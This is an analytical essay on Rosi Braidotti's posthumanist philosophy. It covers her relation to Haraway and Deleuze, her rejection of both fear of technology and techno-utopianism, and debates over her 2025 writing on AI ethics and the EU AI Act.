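Braidotti and Haraway also disagree about Deleuze. Haraway criticised his writing on becoming-woman and becoming-animal in an interview, and Braidotti responded in 2006. She concedes that these texts can be "downright disappointing" but says this is no tragedy, since the best way to follow a philosopher is to betray him a little. Haraway also saw an affinity between her own work and that of Jacques Derrida, the founder of deconstruction, but Braidotti finds little and thinks Haraway is closer to Deleuze. Braidotti is entitled to that reading, though it makes Haraway look more like Braidotti than Haraway may have wished.

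Haraway's work on "companion species" widens the idea of family to include the animals people live with, and treats a dog as a significant other that is nevertheless very different from a human being. Deleuze was dismissive of pets, and his becoming-animal leads away from the household towards a shared, impersonal life force that Braidotti calls *zoe*, a Greek word for life. Braidotti admires both approaches, but they imply different obligations. Someone who regards a dog as kin owes something to that particular dog and would not accept another animal in its place, but it is much less clear what anyone owes to a force that runs through all living things.

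Haraway was wary of the word "posthuman" and had stopped using it by then. She puts more weight on accountability for colonialism and fascism, and describes herself as still a child of the Enlightenment. Braidotti reports this caution but still classes Haraway under "high posthumanism", a label she immediately qualifies.

Haraway and Braidotti also differ about sex, though Braidotti mostly passes over this. In the manifesto, Haraway's cyborg belongs to a "postgender world", whereas Braidotti insists that men and women enter any becoming from different positions. Haraway noticed this. Her endorsement of *Metamorphoses*, which Powell's reprints, is promotional, but it praises Braidotti for "never forgetting the subject structured in sexual difference", which Haraway's own cyborg lacked.

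### Do actual bodies get lost?

Some critics object that theories like Haraway's and Braidotti's cannot account for violence. Braidotti wrote in 2006 of "the primacy of relations over substances", meaning that a thing's relations make it what it is. But violence, the critics argue, requires a body that already exists and can be damaged by something outside it. Spinoza, whom Braidotti claims as an ancestor, thought that only an external cause can destroy a thing, and that an encounter can weaken a body as well as strengthen it. If everything belongs to one web of relations, the critics say, nothing is outside anything else, and an assault is only a change in the web. The extinction of a species would not count as a loss either, since the matter it was made of still exists. They add that blurring boundaries tends to suit aggressors, who already ignore the boundaries of others.

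Braidotti's theory does include bodies. In 2002 she defined a body by its capacity "to affect and be affected", an idea from Spinoza, and in 2006 she described it as stable enough to change without being destroyed. The workers' frail bodies, like those of the asylum seekers in chapter 1, are particular bodies that suffer for particular reasons. In her 2005 article on feminism, Braidotti distinguishes the sexualised bodies of women, the racialised bodies of natives and the naturalised bodies of animals, and says that each has been ranked as inferior.

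However, the critics are right about some of her writing on zoe. In the same 2002 article, five pages after discussing the workers' sweat and blood, she offers the virus and the parasite as models, as she would again in 2005–06. She admits that they treat their hosts with a "selfish cruelty", but calls this "a mere detail in a much broader picture". The cruelty is no mere detail to the host, and she would not call it one if a factory owner were responsible, although he too lives off other bodies. She pays attention to individual bodies when she writes about power, but tends to neglect them when she writes about life in general.

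Csicsery-Ronay raised a similar problem about the manifesto in 1998. Haraway says there that we have all been injured and need to regenerate, like a salamander regrowing a leg. He asks how someone who was never whole can be injured. Braidotti's concept of sustainability offers a decent answer. A body is injured when something pushes it past what it can sustain, so that it can do less than before, even if it was never whole or self-contained. A worker whose eyesight fails after years at a microscope has been harmed in this sense, even if many connections made her who she is.

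The oncomouse is a harder case. Its makers built the disease into it, so there is no earlier, healthier state to compare it with. To say that they harmed it, one has to compare it with an ordinary mouse and what mice can usually do. That comparison assumes that a mouse has a nature of its own. The critics want to keep this idea, but Braidotti's view that relations come before substances makes it hard to defend.

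## Why does she reject both fear of technology and techno-utopianism?

Braidotti rejects fear of technology because people who fear it often want to protect human nature, and she doubts that there is a fixed human nature to protect. She also rejects techno-utopianism, because many enthusiasts hope to leave the body behind. She had already refused both positions in a 1996 essay, which the Vasulka Kitchen Wiki reproduces as *Cyberfeminism with Difference*. Cyberfeminism was a movement of artists, hackers and theorists who wanted women to use digital technology for their own ends. In the essay, Braidotti distances herself "equally" from postmodernists who were euphoric about cyberspace and from the "prophets of doom" who mourned classical humanism. The euphoric postmodernists expected to try on one new body after another in cyberspace. Classical humanism made a rational and supposedly universal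 "Man" the measure of all things.

She kept this argument for decades. Rowman & Littlefield reprinted the essay as *Cyberfeminism with a difference* in 2002, the year *Metamorphoses* was published. In an article from the same year, Braidotti writes that contemporary culture reacts to the cyber-world with a "double-pull" of hype and nostalgia, and she used nearly the same sentence in 2005–06. In *The Posthuman* (2013), she distinguishes three possible responses: playful attempts to perfect the body, moral panic about human nature, and the "profit-minded pursuit of genetic and neural capital". Treating profit separately is an improvement because companies can make money whether people are hopeful or frightened, by selling them enhancements or security.

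### The case against fear

Braidotti objects to nostalgia mainly because the people who feel it misdescribe themselves. In the 1996 essay she calls it "a hasty and unintelligent response" and says that nostalgic people deny the historical conditions their nostalgia comes from. For example, someone who wishes that childbirth were natural again may be alive only because her mother had a Caesarean, in which case she never had the body untouched by technology that she misses.

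This argument works against a wish to go back, but not against people who accept the technology they already depend on and fear the next version. A man with a pacemaker, for example, can reasonably worry about a new model that a hacker could access.

Braidotti also asks who was better off in the past. The collapsing certainties included male authority and compulsory heterosexuality, so she describes the crisis as, for feminists, a "joyful opening up of new possibilities". Ferreira reports a similar argument in chapter 5 of *Metamorphoses*, where the cyber-imaginary expresses both the fear of the majority, typically a white, heterosexual, property-owning man whose certainties are crumbling, and the political hopes of minorities who have chosen change. That division is too neat, because a typist whose job disappears also has reason to be afraid, even though she never belonged to that majority.

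Braidotti opposes nostalgia but leaves room for grief. In 1996 she complained that mainstream culture "refuses to mourn" its humanist certainties, and she admired science-fiction writers for lingering over the death of "Man". She also wanted burial rites for the old idea of Woman. On this view, people feel nostalgia when they won't admit that something has died. By 2005–06 she had become less sympathetic to mourning too. She called mourning and melancholia a dominant ideology in capitalist culture and didn't want to reduce ethics to them.

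Chapter 4 of *Metamorphoses* approaches fear through monsters. In the Prologue, Braidotti says that the fascination with mutants and hybrids expresses both anxiety about the speed of change and "the poverty of the social imaginary", the shared stock of images through which a society pictures itself. Her 1996 reading of the film *Alien* illustrates this. The ship's computer is called Mother and is hostile to the heroine, and the creature breeds by laying eggs inside people. The film-makers imagined a new way of producing life but could picture it only through an old horror of mothers. In the essay *Metamorphic Others and Nomadic Subjects*, Braidotti explains that such figures are useful because they offer the dominant group "privileged negative mirror-images" of itself.

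Braidotti wants to keep monster stories. By Ferreira's account, she recommends science fiction, horror and cyberpunk in chapter 4 because they can shift the focus away from human beings. Bobaru extends the argument to artificial intelligence in *The Monstrous Posthuman*, treating the monster's return amid fears of automation and artificial consciousness as a "structural symptom" of how institutions deal with what is alien to them.

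But a fear that is a symptom of something else can also be a warning. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, a man makes a living being and abandons it, so worrying about careless inventors is a sound response to the book. Reading fear as a symptom makes it easy to explain a fear without asking whether it is justified. Zachary Braiterman makes a related complaint in his post on Jewish Philosophy Place, where he writes that Braidotti "blithely" dismisses people who fear radical change as hopeless and hidebound.

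### The case against escape

In the 1996 essay, Braidotti says that the last thing Western culture needs is a new version of "the old myth of transcendence as flight from the body". Her objection is partly about the different positions of men and women. Following Simone de Beauvoir, she argues that men lost touch with their bodies in coming to represent humanity in general, while women were reduced to their bodies. A cyberspace without bodies therefore offers men more of the disembodiment they already had. She mocks cyberpunk heroes who long to dissolve into the Matrix, a word related to the Latin for mother, and calls this a little boy's return to "Big Mama".

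She isn't entirely against dissolving, though. A few lines later she demands "our own transcendental dimension" on behalf of the "riot girls", so in 1996 she objected to whose dream it was at least as much as to the dream itself. Her later criticism of techno-transcendence is more consistent. In 2005–06 she described it as a flight from the embodied self into the "fake transcendence" of a machine, and wanted a more flowing relationship between people and technology instead.

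Her best example of the gap between what technology promises and what it produces is *The Lawnmower Man*, a film from the early 1990s. A scientist uses virtual reality to expand the mind of a mentally disabled man, who becomes a great lover, then a killer, and finally a kind of god. When he tries to share his visions with his girlfriend, the technology that expanded his mind drives her permanently insane. One mediocre film proves little, but Braidotti sensibly concludes that "it takes more than machinery to really alter patterns of thought".

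In 1996 she also wrote that talk of a world beyond gender masked a growing gender gap in access to computers and in programming and design work, and a similar gap between rich and poor countries. The workers who assemble the equipment see the dream of escape differently. In 2005–06 she added that the ideology of people who "desire to be wired" is part of the economy of biotechnological capitalism, because a customer who thinks her body is unfinished will keep buying improvements.

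In her 2002 article, Braidotti says that "the techno-hype is over" and that people should now hand over their "pound of flesh". Among the harms she lists is the use of Prozac or other mood drugs by millions of women in rich countries. This example is doubtful, since many of these women were ill and the drugs helped. Their use would count as a harm only where a doctor prescribed them for misery caused by a woman's job or marriage.

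In a 1996 passage that Braidotti quotes in 2005–06, Anne Balsamo, an American scholar of technology and culture, describes hope and dread growing at the same time. She writes that replacement body parts have become a realistic possibility and have encouraged "a fantastic dream of immortality", yet the same culture has a "palpable fear" of contamination and flesh-eating bacteria. Braidotti concludes that people deny the body in fantasy while becoming more preoccupied with it.

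The hope of immortality can feed the dread of infection, because someone who thinks of death as a technical fault will see every infection as a failure of control. If that is right, the same person can feel both euphoria and fear, and can't cure one by switching to the other. Balsamo's passage shows only that the hope and the dread occur together, however, not that the hope causes the dread. The dread is also better founded, since drug-resistant bacteria exist and nobody has become immortal.

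### A "passionately distant" stance

Braidotti's alternative, in both 2002 and 2005–06, is to be "passionately distant". The phrase echoes Haraway's "passionate detachment", which the 1996 essay explains through a contrast with satellites. Satellite images seem to show everything from nowhere, so nobody has to answer for what they show. Haraway wanted observers to be connected to what they look at and accountable for their view of it. A critic who takes this approach to technology admits that she lives with it and cares about it, but keeps enough distance to assess what harm it does and to whom.

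Braidotti judged particular uses of virtual reality rather than the technology itself. She thought it useful in medicine and architecture but dull in video games, and she worried about programs that allowed "virtual rape and virtual murder". She also praised the artists Catherine Richards and Nell Tenhaaf for using it to challenge the idea that sight is superior to the other senses.

Her judgments suggest that she would ask of any technology whether it treats the body as something to get rid of, who profits and who goes without, and whether it changes how people live together or repeats old roles in a new form. An insulin pump doesn't treat the body as something to get rid of, since it lets a diabetic go on living in hers. If poor patients cannot afford the pump, Braidotti can criticise its price without objecting to the device itself.

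These are good questions, but they don't amount to a rule, because she doesn't say how to weigh the answers when they conflict. For example, a company might develop an excellent treatment for a rare disease only because it expects to charge a very high price. In *The Posthumanities in an Era of Unexpected Consequences*, Braidotti and Fuller write that the posthuman condition connects people and things, machine learning included, in ways that are "normatively neutral but loaded with implications". A connection between people and machines is therefore not good or bad simply because it exists. Sustainability limits how much change a person should undergo, but it doesn't determine who should bear the burden of somebody else's improvement.

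### Artificial intelligence in 2025

Braidotti applies her rejection of both positions most directly to a current technology in the essay *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025). She writes from "an assumption of *technophilia*" and takes "pride and joy" in science, but is concerned about who controls it. Her main target is transhumanism, the project of using technology to enhance or surpass the human being, which she associates with Elon Musk and other technology billionaires. She contrasts it with critical posthumanism, which combines criticism of "Man" with attention to power, the body and the environment. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, explains that the "post" in the name refers to what comes after humanism rather than after the human.

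Braidotti faults transhumanists for focusing on the distant future, such as settlements on Mars, while neglecting the damage to the Earth now. She also says that they ignore the social and economic effects of technology. The first criticism needs qualifying, because long-term planning isn't utopian in itself, and people who worry about the climate in 2200 do it too. The second is too sweeping, since James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that everyone should have access to enhancement. Her criticism fits the movement's billionaires better than the movement as a whole.

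Braidotti's most interesting objection is to what she calls "pan-humanity". Companies and their critics both talk about AI as something that will save or threaten humanity, as though humanity were one group with one interest. An appeal to "the defence of humanity", she writes, "does not cut it for me". She replies that many people have never counted as fully human. She is thinking of migrants under automated border surveillance and of people whom face-recognition systems misidentify because of their race. She also asks who will get the enhancements and who will choose them.

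Braidotti calls AI "computational statistics to the nth power". This fairly describes how developers train AI, but it is a poor guide to what AI does in late 2026, when AI agents write software and prove mathematical theorems. Her argument hardly depends on the description, though, because biased data, surveillance and concentrated ownership do harm however capable the system is.

The essay broadly keeps her 2002 position. Its technophilia dates back at least to 1996, when she described a move away from technophobia "towards a more technophilic approach". But she has changed her mind about fear. She now says that women, migrants and Black and indigenous people face smart technologies with "an extra degree of trepidation", and treats this as a reasonable response to their position. She also finds "acute fears" about female empowerment and ethnic replacement among the billionaires, alongside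 their dreams of space. This applies Balsamo's pairing of hope and dread to politics, and it is more accurate than a division between fearful men and hopeful minorities.

Her remedies have also changed. In 1996 she put most of her hope in artists, irony and parody. In 2025 she still wants activists to subvert the technology from within and build open, decentralised alternatives, but she also wants states to regulate it, "for instance along the lines proposed by the European Commission". The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few.

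Regulation supplies the definite rules that Braidotti's passionately distant stance lacks, but the Act's rules don't cover everything she objects to. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't address her worry about automated weapons, and it permits many border-control systems under conditions. Even if engineers removed all racial bias from a face-recognition system, Braidotti would presumably still object to its use for surveillance, but she would need a principle about when a state may watch people at all to explain why.

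### The humanist criticisms

Some critics think posthumanists have been too welcoming to AI. In *Humanism strikes back?* (AI and Society, 2025), Cadman, Tanner and Pang warn that these scholars may end up promoting technologies that revive the humanism they oppose. For example, a chatbot appeals to posthumanists because it seems to show that speech and reasoning are not uniquely human, but it could also revive the humanist ideal because its makers designed it to resemble an articulate, rational person. Cadman and colleagues argue that technical systems that develop without human supervision differ in kind from other material things that act on the world, and that posthumanists need to treat them separately.

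Braidotti anticipates part of this criticism when she attacks corporate "pan-humanism", warning that AI can bring back a single model of the human. But she is vulnerable to the rest of it. In 2025 she lists bacteria, animals, plants and algorithms as non-humans with which people are always intermingled, although an algorithm, unlike bacteria, usually has owners who decide what it is for.

The Marxist critic Jan Rehmann goes further and wants to return to humanism. His article *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand* (Historical Materialism, September 2026) traces a line of thinkers from Louis Althusser through Deleuze and Foucault to Judith Butler and the physicist-philosopher Karen Barad. He argues that in all of them, people as agents disappear behind structures, discourses or matter, which relieves people of responsibility and paralyses them when ecological catastrophe and a "hightech-fascist transhumanism"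 threaten. He wants an anti-fascism that recovers the humanist spirit of the Internationale.

Rehmann does not include Braidotti among his cases, though Deleuze is her main source. She could fairly reply that she has insisted on accountability throughout, names Musk in her opening paragraph and calls for "democratic accountability" over technology. She and Rehmann also have the same opponents. Yet she sometimes writes in the way he describes, as in "Artificial intelligence programmes attempt to eradicate 'difference'". It would be more useful to know which company chose the data and which agency bought the product.

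In *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim* (2025), the sociologist Mark Carrigan worries that posthumanists may have unintentionally provided an intellectual basis for treating language models as legal persons. In an earlier text (2022), he keeps human beings at the centre because these technologies come from human productive capacities, working through organisations and markets.

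But he doesn't want the old humanism either. He follows the Italian sociologist Pierpaolo Donati, who argues that if humanists define people by their individual abilities, they will have to narrow that definition each time a machine acquires one. Donati instead defines people through their relations. Braidotti also thinks that relations make people what they are, but Donati's humanism requires human relations to have a special status, which she puts in doubt by including algorithms.

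The legal scholar Andrej Krištofík (2026) disagrees with the humanists in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He uses Braidotti and the philosopher Luciano Floridi's information ethics to challenge the "human-centric" premise of the AI Act. Krištofík argues that the Act relies on an outdated division between humans and machines that prevents it from reaching its own goals. He would extend legal protection to non-human actors and the environment, which he thinks would protect human values more fully.

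So Braidotti recommends the Commission's approach, while Krištofík finds a reason in her work to rebuild its foundations. The two positions are compatible, because one can support a law and want a better justification for it. Krištofík's position is arguably more consistent with her philosophy, because she distrusts appeals to humanity in general. But it also inherits from her the difficulty of justifying a choice between non-human things. A court that protected both a river and a language model would have to decide what to do when cooling the model's data centre drained the river. Braidotti would surely side with the river, but she would need a reason other than its being non-human, since the model is non-human too.
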